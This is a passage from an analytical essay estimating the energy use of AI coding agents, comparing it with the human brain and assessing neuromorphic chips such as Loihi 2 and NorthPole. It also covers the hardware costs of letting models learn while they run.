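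| | Tokens | Watt-hours per 1,000 | Kilowatt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 3.07 billion | 0.032 | 98 |
| New input | 115 million | 0.32 | 37 |
| Output | 13 million | 0.96 | 12 |

The total is 147 kilowatt-hours. Adding Watershed's 10% for cooling and other overheads gives 162, close to Hausfather's 170.

Cache reads account for two-thirds of the result, and their energy is a guess based on a price. If a cached token takes 1% as much energy as a new one, the total falls to about 65 kilowatt-hours; at 25%, it rises to about 325. These assumptions account for nearly all of Hausfather's range. Two other published methods he tried also gave results within that range.

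The other two factors are also uncertain. Watershed derived them from Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a median prompt to its Gemini chatbot. Google didn't say how many tokens that prompt involved, so Watershed assumed about 500. If the true number was 1,000, both factors should be half as large. Watershed also warns that fixed factors tend to underestimate the energy used by agents with long contexts, because each output token takes more energy as the context grows.

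Vartziotis and colleagues tried to include that energy. Their engineer used 0.99 billion tokens, of which 95% were cache reads, almost the same share as Hausfather's. But they estimate that this used 248 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 105 to 585. That is 250 watt-hours per million tokens, nearly five times Hausfather's 53. Counting only the output tokens gives 10 kilowatt-hours for the same work.

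Their estimate is probably too high. About 90% of its computing energy comes from reading the cache, and they calibrated that part of the model on requests with only 500 tokens of input. In one version of the calculation, they used the energy that an H100 needs to read its memory at full speed, and their lower estimate fell from 105 kilowatt-hours to 33. That is 33 watt-hours per million tokens, slightly less than Hausfather's figure.

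Outside estimates can also miss savings that large providers make. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2026) finds that prominent public estimates for ordinary queries are 4 to 20 times too high because they don't assume realistic conditions for large-scale use. A token count is a rough guide to energy even when the model is known. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) compared three systems for software engineering, and the one that processed the fewest tokens used the most energy.

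Hausfather's 170 kilowatt-hours is therefore a reasonable middle estimate, but the true figure could lie outside the stated range. It is very unlikely to be as low as 0.3 kilowatt-hours, which is what 1,138 prompts would have used at the chatbot rate of 0.24 watt-hours each.

### Chatbot replies, coding sessions and whole days

Estimates of the energy a chatbot uses per reply vary much less than estimates for agents. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* puts a typical GPT-4o query at 0.3 watt-hours, and Oviedo and colleagues find a median of 0.31. Ostrovsky gives 0.6 for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

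| | Watt-hours | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reply from a free chatbot | 0.6 | Ostrovsky |
| Median Claude Code session | 41 | Couch |
| Agent task with 5 to 50 model calls | 50 to 500 | Watershed |
| Average prompt to Claude Code | 150 | Hausfather |
| Median Claude Code session | 600 | Hausfather |
| Benchmark coding task on a dedicated server | 830 | Luo and colleagues |
| Median day with Claude Code | 1,300 | Couch |
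| Average day with Claude Code | 3,000 | Hausfather |

Only the figure from Luo and colleagues comes from power meters on the machine that ran the agent. Watershed estimated its range by scaling up the energy of a chatbot prompt.

The two figures for a Claude Code session differ by a factor of 15, mainly because the sessions differed in size. Couch's median session had 24 calls and 592,000 tokens, while Hausfather's had more than 100 calls and about ten million tokens. Their conversions from tokens to energy are similar, at 39 watt-hours per million cached tokens for Couch and 32 for Hausfather. Couch took Epoch AI's estimate of 40 watt-hours for a query with 100,000 tokens of input and divided it between input and output in proportion to Anthropic's prices. Couch calls the result "napkin math". Both conversions rely on prices, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

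An agent's energy use can vary even when it repeats the same job. Bai and colleagues ran eight leading models on a standard set of coding tasks in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026). According to a summary in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), the agents used roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat, and token use differed by a factor of up to 30 between runs of the same task. An operator therefore can't predict the energy of a single job very well from its description.

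### One agent and one brain

Hausfather's 3.0 kilowatt-hours a day averages 125 watts over 24 hours. That is about six times the 20 watts a brain uses and slightly more than the roughly 100 watts a whole body uses at rest. At average American prices of 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 45 to 60 cents a day.

The gap is surprisingly small, but the comparison isn't like for like. A brain runs day and night, while Hausfather's agents worked only when he gave them something to do. On some days several agents ran at once, so 125 watts isn't the power use of a single agent. The figure also leaves out the energy used to train the model.

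An agent that never stopped would use much more energy. If the server that Luo and colleagues tested ran its agent around the clock, it would use 34 kilowatt-hours a day, more than the 29 an average American household uses. The server would draw 1,406 watts, 70 times as much as a human brain, and the electricity would cost $5 to $7 a day.

Running only one agent on that server was inefficient. The server used 63 times as much energy per output token as the same machine did when answering 16 chat requests a second. Sharing it wouldn't eliminate all of the extra energy use, because an agent's long context takes energy no matter how many others share the chip.

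Judging by Hausfather's figures, an agent in a data centre seems to use a similar amount of power, even with sharing. His 14,000 calls used an average of 12 watt-hours each. He doesn't report how long they took, but if a call and the command that follows it take 30 seconds to a minute, an agent in constant use would draw between about 700 and 1,500 watts. A busy agent on a leading model therefore probably uses about a kilowatt, or 50 times as much power as a brain.

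An agent that runs all day can save energy by working only at intervals, which a brain can't do. Suppose an agent using Llama 3.1 8B wakes once an hour, processes 68,000 tokens of context from scratch and writes 247 tokens. The formula from Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues gives 12 watt-hours of GPU energy a day for these 24 calls, an average of half a watt. If the agent woke every minute and its cache was still in storage, it would average 11 watts.

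An agent that mostly waits can therefore use less power than a brain if it shares its hardware. Examining a continuous stream of video with a large model, however, takes a lot of energy.

### Is it cheaper than a minimum wage?

People who think the brain's efficiency is irrelevant sometimes argue that even if a machine used 10,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would cost less than a minimum-wage worker's pay. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does roughly 10,000 times as many operations per joule as an H100 serving a single user.

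Such a machine would draw 200 kilowatts. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a low price that a large industrial customer might get, it would cost $14 an hour to power. That is about twice the American federal minimum wage of $7.25, but less than the minimum wage in several states, where it is above $15. At 15 to 20 cents, the cost is $30 to $40 an hour, more than any state's minimum wage. So the claim is true only where power is cheap and wages are fairly high.

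The argument also leaves out the cost of the chips. After allowing for cooling and other equipment, 200 kilowatts can power about 114 H100s. These cost about $3 million at 2025 prices, or $68 an hour if they run continuously for five years. That brings the machine's total cost to roughly $80 to $110 an hour, before counting the servers and the building. This is a senior engineer's pay rather than a minimum wage, but the machine could still be worth buying if it did a senior engineer's work.

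With electricity at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, the machine could have at most 17 H100s before it cost more than a worker paid $15 an hour. Those H100s would draw 30 kilowatts, or 1,500 times a brain's power. The original claim is therefore too generous by a factor of about seven, but its main point still holds, because a machine can be much less efficient than a brain and still be affordable. Today's agents are far below this limit. At one kilowatt, an agent's electricity costs 15 to 20 cents an hour.

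At current prices, electricity is a small part of what the customer pays. On a typical day, Couch used tokens worth $15 to $20. The estimated 1,300 watt-hours they required would cost 20 to 26 cents at the same electricity prices, a little over 1% of that amount.

Energy does limit a single agent that has to carry its own power supply. An agent that draws one kilowatt would empty a one-kilowatt-hour battery in an hour, regardless of the price of electricity.

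### A billion agents

Energy becomes a serious constraint for data centres when they run very many agents. If a billion people used agents as heavily as Hausfather does, the agents would draw an average of 125 gigawatts. That is about four times the 30 gigawatts of capacity that AI data centres had at the end of 2025, and slightly more than the electricity American industry uses. Hausfather's range of 1.2 to 5.9 kilowatt-hours a day per user corresponds to 50 to 246 gigawatts, so even the low end exceeds the 2025 capacity.

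A billion agents drawing 125 gigawatts would use about 1,100 terawatt-hours a year. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* collects the main estimates for the United States, where data centres of all kinds used about 180 terawatt-hours in 2024. The highest estimate for 2030 is 793 terawatt-hours. The agents would use more than that, though they would be spread around the world.

The average also understates the capacity that operators would have to build. Most people work during the day, so demand would peak in the afternoon on each continent, and moving work to data centres on the other side of the world would only partly even it out. Mytton points out that, besides GPUs, agents need many ordinary processors to run commands, search for information and coordinate the work. Measurements by Luo and colleagues show this on a small scale.

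The figure of 125 gigawatts would be a poor forecast. It has the same weakness as the earlier forecasts Mytton criticises, which simply multiplied the energy of a query by the growth in users. Hausfather is a heavy user, and most people don't have 20 jobs a day for a coding agent. Chips and models will also improve. If the agents did the same amount of work each day, an efficiency gain of 40% a year would cut 125 gigawatts to 30 in a little over four years.

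The energy agents will need depends mostly on how many tokens they use to do useful work. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests tracking the number of tokens an agent uses to do what a person does in a working day. Its benchmark is an average in the low millions to low tens of millions of tokens, and some current agents for software and analysis seem to be in that range. At Hausfather's 53 watt-hours per million tokens, ten million tokens a day would take 0.53 kilowatt-hours. That averages 22 watts over 24 hours, almost the same as a human brain uses, and a billion such agents would need 22 gigawatts.

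Hausfather used 57 million tokens a day, though his agents may have done more work than one person does in a day. Daily use could also rise, because agents use more tokens when they reason for longer or check their work more often.

A billion agents running continuously at a kilowatt each would need 1,000 gigawatts, more than eight times the average power use of American industry. The 30 gigawatts that existed at the end of 2025 could have run 30 million of them, or 240 million agents used as Hausfather uses his, if the data centres had done nothing else. A chip that used a tenth of the energy would save little money for the person paying for one of these agents, but it would let the same power supply run ten times as many.

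## What neuromorphic chips have achieved so far

Neuromorphic chips could in theory run agents on much less energy, and since 2025 researchers have tested this with language models. In the best-documented case, a small model on Intel's Loihi 2 used a little over half as much energy per token as similar models on a small GPU. However, with better software and a number format with fewer bits, the same GPU can run a model twenty times as large at the same speed.

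### A language model on 24 Loihi 2 chips

An ordinary transformer fits Loihi 2 poorly because the chip has little memory and a KV cache grows with every token. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu et al., 2025) uses a model with no KV cache. The model's design, from *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2024), also avoids matrix multiplication, the main operation in most neural networks.

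Every weight in the model's main layers is −1, 0 or 1, apart from a shared scaling factor, so the chip only has to subtract an input, ignore it or add it. With inputs of 5, 2 and 3 and weights of 1, 0 and −1, the result is 5 − 3 = 2. Zhu and colleagues tried similar restrictions on attention, the part of a transformer that compares each token with earlier ones, but the model failed to learn. They replaced attention with a recurrent unit, which keeps a fixed number of values and updates each value h at every token:

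h(t) = f(t) · h(t−1) + (1 − f(t)) · c(t)

Here c(t) is new information from the current token, and f(t), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value to keep. This resembles the leak in a spiking neuron, except that the network calculates a new leak factor for every token. The version on Loihi 2 has 370 million weights and 24 layers, each of which stores 1,024 of these values. At 16 bits per value, the model's entire memory of a text takes up 49 kilobytes, however long the text is.

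Abreu and colleagues put one layer on each of 24 chips and compared the system with two NVIDIA GPUs, the H100 and the Jetson Orin Nano (a small board for use inside devices). Each machine handled one request at a time, and the GPUs used 16-bit numbers. Energy is in millijoules (thousandths of a joule) per token.

| Model and hardware | Tokens generated per second | Energy to generate | Energy to read, 500-token input | Energy to read, 8,000-token input |
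|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatMul-free 370M, Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 405 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| MatMul-free 370M, H100 | 13.4 | 10,100 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| Transformer 370M, H100 | 22.4 | 5,500 | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama-style 400M, Jetson | 14.3 | 723 | 11.7 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2 500M, Jetson | 13.4 | 791 | 17.9 | 4.4 |

Loihi 2 generated text about three times as fast as the Jetson. It drew more power, about 17 watts against 10, but used less energy because it finished sooner.

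These figures were measured on a system that lacked the first layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and the last, which turns numbers into a prediction of the next token. The last layer alone would need about seven more chips. The researchers had estimated from a single-chip test that the system would use 59 millijoules per generated token. The 24-chip system used seven times as much, partly because the estimate left out communication between chips. They expect further optimisation to bring the figure close to 59 millijoules.

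The model is weak, averaging 39.6% on six multiple-choice tests of language and common sense, where random guessing would score about 33%. Qwen2 500M, which isn't much larger, scored 51.1%. Most of the difference probably comes from training, because a transformer that Zhu and colleagues trained on the same data as the MatMul-free model scored only 41.1%. The two designs were even closer at 2.7 billion weights, where the MatMul-free model scored 49.9% and the transformer scored 50.7%.

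Zhu and colleagues project that their design will overtake transformers at about 10²³ FLOP of training. They extrapolate from three model sizes, the largest of which used about 1.6×10²¹ FLOP, so the projected crossover would take about 60 times as much compute as their largest model.

### The projected 37-fold speed-up

The signals in the MatMul-free model are mostly non-zero, so Loihi 2 can skip little of the computation. In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the model further to produce more zeros. They gave the input of each layer's weight matrices a threshold, Δ, and set every signal between −Δ and Δ to zero. Training adjusted the thresholds and penalised the model for non-zero signals.

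The most aggressive version skipped 76% of the operations, and its average score on four tests fell from 41.9% to 39.7%. Guessing would score about 31% on those tests, so the model lost a fifth of its margin over chance, though the paper describes the loss as minimal. A milder version skipped 64% of the operations and lost 0.6 points, which looks like the better trade-off.

Richter and colleagues didn't run either version on Loihi 2. They took the measured speed of the original model and multiplied it by two factors:

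speed-up = 1/r × 1/(0.8 + 0.2ρ)

Here r is the share of operations that remain, and ρ is the share of signals between chips that are not zero. For generating text, r is 0.20 and ρ is 0.67, so the speed-up is 5 × 1.07, or about 5.4. This raises the projected speed from 41.5 to 224 tokens per second. The formula assumes that the time for each layer shrinks in proportion to its operations. If a tenth of that time were fixed, the factor of 5 would fall to 3.6. The earlier one-chip energy estimate was off by a factor of seven, which is another reason for caution.

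The paper's headline figures are 37 times the throughput and one-sixteenth of the energy per token of a transformer on an edge GPU (a small GPU inside a device). Both are for reading a 500-token input, compared with Qwen2 500M on the Jetson. For generating text, which takes up most of a chatbot's time, the projected gains are about 17-fold in speed and 11-fold in energy. For reading an 8,000-token input, they are only sixfold and fourfold, because the Jetson is more efficient when it processes more tokens in parallel.

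The MatMul-free language model that ran on Loihi 2 had 370 million parameters, although Richter and colleagues call it the only billion-parameter language model on neuromorphic hardware. A version with 2.7 billion parameters ran only on conventional hardware, and the speed and energy projections are all for the 370-million-parameter version.

### Larger spiking models on other hardware

Some larger models have run on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. *Neuromorphic spike-based large language model* (2025) describes a spiking model with 1.5 billion parameters that generated 161.8 tokens per second on an FPGA. The FPGA was 2.2 times as fast as an NVIDIA A800 GPU and 19.8 times as energy-efficient.

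By that ratio, the A800 produced about 74 tokens per second. Its memory bandwidth of roughly 2,000 gigabytes per second would allow more than 600 with 16-bit weights, so the GPU was running far below its potential. The FPGA's power figure of 13.8 watts also covers only dynamic power, the part that depends on activity, which can leave out much of the total. An FPGA prototype by Zhu and colleagues drew 13.67 watts while working and 13.68 watts while idle, so its dynamic power was too small to measure.

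That prototype is also the source of a much-repeated claim that a billion-parameter model can run on about 13 watts, less power than a brain uses. Zhu and colleagues measured one layer on the prototype, which took 43 milliseconds to run. The speed of 23.8 tokens per second for a 1.3-billion-parameter model is a projection that assumes a redesign would make the slowest part about 64 times faster.

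Two 2026 projects converted much more capable models into spiking form. In *SpikeMLLM*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026) converted models that handle both text and images, with up to 72 billion parameters. The largest scored about 1.2% below the original on average. They report that their design for a custom accelerator has 9 times the throughput and 25.8 times the power efficiency of a GPU using 16-bit numbers.

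The method in *SpikeMLLM* shows how little now separates spiking from ordinary arithmetic. Expressing a signal with 16 possible levels by counting spikes takes 15 time steps. The method cuts this to three by giving spikes in successive steps values of 1, 2 and 4, with a separate sign. A signal of 5 becomes a spike in the first step and another in the third, which is 5 in binary, processed one digit at a time. A conventional chip could process numbers the same way.

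In *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) converted text models with 7 to 14 billion parameters into spiking models. They report seven times less energy use than earlier spiking language models, and up to 13 times less than a conventional 4-bit version. They offer the model as inspiration for future neuromorphic chips, so these savings are better read as a reason to build such a chip than as the performance of an existing one.

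| Model | Hardware | Baseline | Reported gain | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatMul-free, 370M | 24 Loihi 2 chips | Jetson Orin Nano, 16-bit | 3× speed, about half the energy | Measured, without first and last layers |
| Sparse MatMul-free, 370M | Loihi 2 | Jetson Orin Nano, 16-bit | 37× speed, 16× less energy | Projected |
| Spiking, 1.5B | FPGA | A800 | 2.2× speed, 19.8× energy efficiency | Measured, dynamic power |
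| SpikeMLLM, up to 72B | Custom accelerator design | GPU, 16-bit | 9× speed, 25.8× power efficiency | From a hardware design |

### NorthPole and the meaning of "neuromorphic"

IBM has run a larger language model on NorthPole, a brain-inspired chip it presented in 2023, though not everyone would call the chip neuromorphic. NorthPole has 256 cores with 192 megabytes of memory in total. The cores store the network's weights, so the chip doesn't fetch them from outside while it runs the network. It calculates with 8-bit, 4-bit or 2-bit numbers.

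In 2024, IBM researchers reported that 16 NorthPole cards ran a language model with 3 billion parameters. Its weights, at 4 bits each, take up 1.5 gigabytes, or 94 megabytes per chip. The cards produced 28,356 tokens per second in total and drew 672 watts, which is 24 millijoules per token. Each user waited less than a millisecond per token. IBM calculated that NorthPole was 72.7 times as energy-efficient as the GPU with the lowest latency. GPUs reach their lowest latency with small batches, where they use the most energy per token, so this comparison favours NorthPole most.

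NorthPole does not use spikes, and its cores follow a fixed schedule, so processing a zero takes as long as processing any other number. Yik, Gallego Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Optimizing Performance Bottlenecks for Neuromorphic Accelerators*, note that people apply the word "neuromorphic" broadly, even to crossbar arrays, but they restrict their study to chips whose cores respond to messages from other cores. If the definition is broad enough to include NorthPole, Richter and colleagues' claim to have the only billion-parameter model fails for a second reason. Under a narrower definition that excludes it, NorthPole's language-model result is still the best from a brain-inspired chip, but it is evidence for local memory and low precision rather than for event-driven operation, which NorthPole does not use.

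### How the baseline decides the result

The Jetson Orin Nano baseline in the Loihi 2 study is very slow compared with the speeds NVIDIA publishes for language models on the same device with 4-bit weights and optimised software.

| Model on the Jetson Orin Nano | Weights | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-style 400M (Abreu and colleagues) | 16-bit | 14 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B (NVIDIA) | 4-bit | 41 |
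| Llama 3.1 8B (NVIDIA) | 4-bit | 14 |

A higher-power mode raises the last two figures to 64.5 and 19.1. NVIDIA has an interest in showing its product at its best, but a customer would also use the faster software.

SmolLM2's weights take up 0.85 gigabytes, almost the same as the 0.8 gigabytes of the 400-million-parameter model, so the board has to fetch about as much data per token for both. Yet it runs SmolLM2 three times as fast. SmolLM2 on the board matches the speed of the MatMul-free model on Loihi 2, despite having more than four times as many parameters. If the board drew 15 watts, the maximum Abreu and colleagues give, it would use about 370 millijoules per token, slightly less than Loihi 2's 405.

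A fair comparison would let the GPU run a model with 4-bit weights, since the MatMul-free model uses even simpler ones. Patel and Singh report that standard methods can compress a language model's weights to 3 or 4 bits with minimal loss of accuracy.

The H100 results have the same problem on a larger scale. An H100 can read the weights of a 370-million-parameter model about 4,500 times a second, yet it generated only 22 tokens per second. It probably spent nearly all its time waiting for software to issue the next small task, which is not how a data centre would use it.

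The number of users matters even more than the software. Reading a prompt gives an idea of the effect, because a chip processes the prompt's tokens in parallel, much like a batch of users. For the same MatMul-free model, the H100 used 25 times as much energy per token as Loihi 2 when generating text for one user, but only 1.6 times as much when reading 500 tokens in parallel. At 8,000 tokens, the H100 used less than half as much energy per token as Loihi 2.

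A data-centre GPU can therefore be more efficient than Loihi 2, even when it runs a much larger model. By the formula that Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues fitted to their measurements, an H100 serving many users consumes 0.2 joules for each token that Llama 3.1 8B generates with a 5,000-token context, half of what Loihi 2 uses for a model one-twentieth the size. Loihi 2's results are most relevant to devices with only one user and no connection to a data centre, and this comparison doesn't apply to them.

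The conventional hardware that neuromorphic chips compete with is also getting faster. Loihi 2 dates from 2021, and Electronic Design's *Mini SOM Brings LLMs to Robots and Drones* reports that the Jetson Orin Nano's successor generates tokens twice as fast as the Orin Nano Super, itself a faster version of the Orin Nano.

### A worm simulation 1,211 times as fast

Neuromorphic chips should be better suited to simulating a nervous system than to running a language model. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* describes a simulation of 300 milliseconds of activity in the worm's 302 neurons. Loihi 2 took 0.026 seconds, more than ten times faster than real time. NEURON, a general simulator popular with neuroscientists, took 31 seconds on a Jetson AGX Orin, a larger module in the same family as the Orin Nano, which made Loihi 2 1,211 times faster.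 Loihi 2 also used about 2,200 times less energy, mostly because it ran for less time, as its power draw was only 1.8 times lower.

Much of the delay has little to do with the worm. In the paper's own control, NEURON took 12.5 seconds to simulate two unconnected neurons. Two neurons leave almost all of a GPU's thousands of arithmetic units idle, so the time must come from the overhead of running 15,000 time steps.

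The full model has 302 neurons and 3,119 connections, and updating all of them at every step takes about 51 million updates in total. If each update needs ten simple operations, a program written for this one model could do the work in perhaps 0.2 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor. By this rough estimate, Loihi 2 would still be about eight times as fast, rather than a thousand times, and would probably use much less energy.

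The energy comparison favours the GPU in one way, because the researchers subtracted the Jetson's idle power but counted all of Loihi 2's. But the two machines didn't run identical models. Loihi 2 used simpler neurons and synapses, and although its spikes closely matched NEURON's, its neurons' voltages agreed only moderately.

The simulated worm also did very little. The researchers stimulated two touch-sensitive neurons in its tail, and no others fired. The model had no muscles or body. Neuroscientists benefit from fast simulations of a nervous system's wiring diagram because they need to repeat them many times, but this model is far from an agent that finds food.

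### What slows these chips down

Yik and colleagues tested Loihi 2 and two commercial chips, BrainChip's AKD1000 and SynSense's Speck, to find what limits them. Reading weights from local memory usually takes the most time, so these chips still have a memory bottleneck, though a small one. In some networks, updating the neurons or sending messages takes longer.

How activity is spread across cores can affect speed more than its average level. Suppose 90% of a network's signals are zero overall, but only half of the signals reaching one core are zero. The other cores must wait while that core does half its full work, so the network runs only twice as fast as it would without zeros, rather than ten times as fast. The overall percentage of skipped operations, which most papers report, therefore predicts speed poorly. Richter and colleagues account for differences in activity between layers when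 they project reading speed, but not between cores within a layer.

Message traffic becomes a problem as networks grow. A layer four times as wide has 16 times as many weights and needs about 16 times as many cores to hold them. It also sends four times as many signals, and nearly every signal has to reach all the cores of the next layer, so the number of messages rises about 64-fold. Going from the MatMul-free model's 1,024 signals per layer to Llama 3 8B's 4,096 would be a fourfold increase in width. A larger machine has more links to carry the messages, but some links become congested before others.

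Intel researchers have measured this congestion. *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha, 2026) predicts how long each step takes from its slowest part, which may be neuron updates, additions, memory reads, traffic on the busiest link or synchronisation. The predictions closely match the times measured on the chip. With a simple rectangular arrangement of cores, a layer's running time grows faster than its size. Better arrangements make it grow in proportion to size, whereas on the ideal machine in Aimone's theory it would hardly grow at all.

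Storing sparse networks is another difficulty. About 35% of the MatMul-free model's weights are zero, and Loihi 2 can skip the additions for those weights. But storing only the non-zero weights would take 7.5 times as much memory as storing every weight, including the zeros, because the chip would have to record each one's position. Expanding the worm model from 18 neurons to 302, a 17-fold increase, raised memory use 121-fold because of the added connections.

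Some of these limits come from immature software. Yik and colleagues trained for sparsity and divided networks among cores more carefully, which made some networks up to 3.9 times as fast as earlier hand-tuned versions, with up to 3.4 times less energy and no loss of accuracy. The Loihi 2 results may therefore understate what the chip can do, just as the GPU baselines understate what GPUs can do. Timcheck and colleagues attribute the slow adoption of neuromorphic chips to the variety of neuromorphic hardware and software and to the head start of conventional chips.

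### The distance to a working agent

NVIDIA's *Edge Computing* suggests Qwen3.8-27B, the model Luo and colleagues used for their coding agent, for running agents on its larger Jetson boards. Qwen3.8-27B has 73 times as many parameters as the model on Loihi 2. At the same number of parameters per chip, it would need about 1,750 Loihi 2 chips, one and a half times as many as Hala Point contains. At 0.7 watts each, as in the 24-chip system, these chips would draw 1.2 kilowatts, compared with an average of 1.4 kilowatts for the two-GPU server that Luo and colleagues measured. This extrapolation is crude, and engineers could probably fit more weights on each chip, but it does not suggest a large power saving.

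The difference in training compute is much greater. By the usual rule of thumb, the 370-million-parameter model took about 3×10¹⁹ FLOP to train, while a recent frontier run takes around 10²⁶, or three million times as much. Such a small model is unlikely to be able to plan a project, whatever chip it runs on.

The fixed memory that makes the model efficient may also be a handicap for agents. The median request to GitHub's coding agent has a context of 68,000 tokens, or roughly 270 kilobytes of plain text. The MatMul-free model would have to store this in 49 kilobytes and would lose most details, whereas a transformer can retrieve the exact name of a function it read an hour earlier. Larger models would have more memory, and an agent can search its files again, but nobody has shown that this design can handle long coding tasks.

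The spiking conversions with 14 and 72 billion parameters suggest that models can remain capable when they use spiking arithmetic. But no neuromorphic machine yet has enough memory to run one, so nobody has measured the energy this would take.

### What a fair test would be

Timcheck and colleagues report that neuromorphic researchers want benchmarks on important real-world tasks, scored by accuracy, energy and latency. For agents, a good test would set a power limit for the whole system, including memory and the host computer, and let each competitor choose its best model and number format. The score would be energy per completed task. If a system uses 1,000 joules per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, it averages 1,250 joules per completed task. A system that uses 300 joules per attempt but succeeds 10% of the time averages 3,000 joules per completed task.

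Such a test should have separate results for one user and for many, because the same GPU can do worse than a neuromorphic chip with one user and better with many. It should also last at least a day and include long idle periods. Event-driven chips have their largest theoretical advantage while waiting, but the language-model results so far come only from busy chips.

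## Whether learning while running needs different hardware

The language models that researchers have run on neuromorphic chips had fixed weights, as do nearly all agents in data centres. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks fixing the weights is a basic mistake. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has founded a company, Oak Lab, to build an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI*.

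Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on Sutton* makes an economic argument for this view, which is that most of the computation spent on a language model goes into running it, and the model learns nothing from that. Olin-Ammentorp adds that GPUs depend on batching, whereas an agent in the physical world has one stream of experience, and that permanently teaching a model something new takes a lot of energy.

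Others doubt the problem is that serious. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has "some evidence" that continual learning is easier than it seems. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects larger versions of today's systems to match human learning without any special method.

Whether learning while running needs different hardware depends largely on how soon an experience has to change the weights. GPUs work well for training on a day's experience all at once, but poorly for updating the weights after each event.

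### Carrying experience forward with fixed weights

An agent with fixed weights can still improve by storing what it learns. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this in six fields. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, which lists electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars. An agent that remembers this can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

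The simplest way for an agent to learn while running is to keep everything in the context, which preserves every detail until the context is full. Hausfather's Claude Code sessions averaged about 2.3 million tokens of new input and output a day, so a million-token context would have filled up in less than half a day. At that rate, the KV cache of Llama 3 8B would grow by about 300 gigabytes a day.

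A summary saves space, but the model has to leave out details before it is clear which ones it will need. It might record that price formats vary but omit which tables use cents. Errors can also build up when a model summarises its own summaries. *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites a study in which a model repeatedly consolidated its written memory. The memory helped at first, but eventually the model did worse than it would have with no memory.

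Written notes keep the exact wording and survive a restart. They help only if the agent realised at the time what was worth recording, and a correct note becomes misleading once the database changes. Retrieval software searches a large store of past text and copies the best matches into the context. It can handle years of records, but a search for headphone prices may miss a note that mentions only cents.

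Periodic retraining puts experience into the weights, where it takes up no context. However, the agent can repeat a mistake for months before the next version arrives, and a developer who trains one model for everybody can't train it on the details of one customer's database. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes continual pre-training, in which developers keep training the existing weights on a mixture of new and old text. Transformer therefore overstates the work involved when it writes that developers have to retrain a model on everything it already knew plus the new material.

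Fixed weights have a safety advantage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that after six months, a model that learns from its users will no longer have the weights its developer evaluated.

Asawa and colleagues found that keeping the full history worked better than specialised memory systems. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement over the same system without memory, compared with 18.2% for keeping a notepad and 8.6% for ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons. ACE also cost the most, at $62.80 per run. The benchmark favours full history because a run is much shorter than months of work, but even the best system missed about three-quarters of the possible improvement.

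### Why changing the weights is expensive

Backpropagation needs intermediate results that inference can discard. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input x by a weight w₁ to get h, then multiply h by a second weight w₂ to get the output y. If x = 2, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5, then h = 6 and y = 3. If the right answer was 4, the output is too low by 1. Backpropagation then raises w₂ in proportion to 1 × h = 6, and w₁ in proportion to 1 × w₂ × x = 1. The chip must therefore have kept h from the forward calculation to adjust w₂, and to adjust w₁ it needs w₂, a weight from a different layer.

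In a large model, the values stored for the backward pass take up a lot of memory. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and passes 4,096 numbers per token from each layer to the next. Saving only those numbers, at 16 bits each, takes 262 kilobytes per token. For the 68,000-token context of a typical coding request, that is 18 gigabytes, which is more than the model's weights take up. The chip would still have to recompute the other intermediate values during the backward pass. Training also takes about three times as many operations per token as inference.

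Frequent updates are especially wasteful because of memory traffic. To update all of a model's weights, a GPU has to read them once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, then write the new values. For Llama 3 8B that moves at least 48 gigabytes, which takes about 4.5 joules at the H100 rate used earlier. If the model updated itself after every token, learning from a token would take three times the memory energy of generating one for a single user. Using one update for every 2,000 tokens would reduce the memory energy of learning to about 2 millijoules per token.

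Learning separately for each user also makes batching less effective. A hundred users of Llama 3 8B can share one 16-gigabyte set of weights, but a hundred personal copies would take 1,600 gigabytes, and the chip would have to read a different copy for each user.

Developers can avoid most of this memory use with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. A square layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has 16.8 million weights. A LoRA adapter of rank 32 adds two tables of 4,096 by 32 to that layer, a total of 262,000 weights, or 1.6% as many. At that ratio, a hundred users would need about 25 gigabytes of personal weights, which would fit on one H100 along with the 16 gigabytes of shared weights. According to Transformer, adapters are good for small changes, but no number of them will turn a model into one for an entirely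 different subject.

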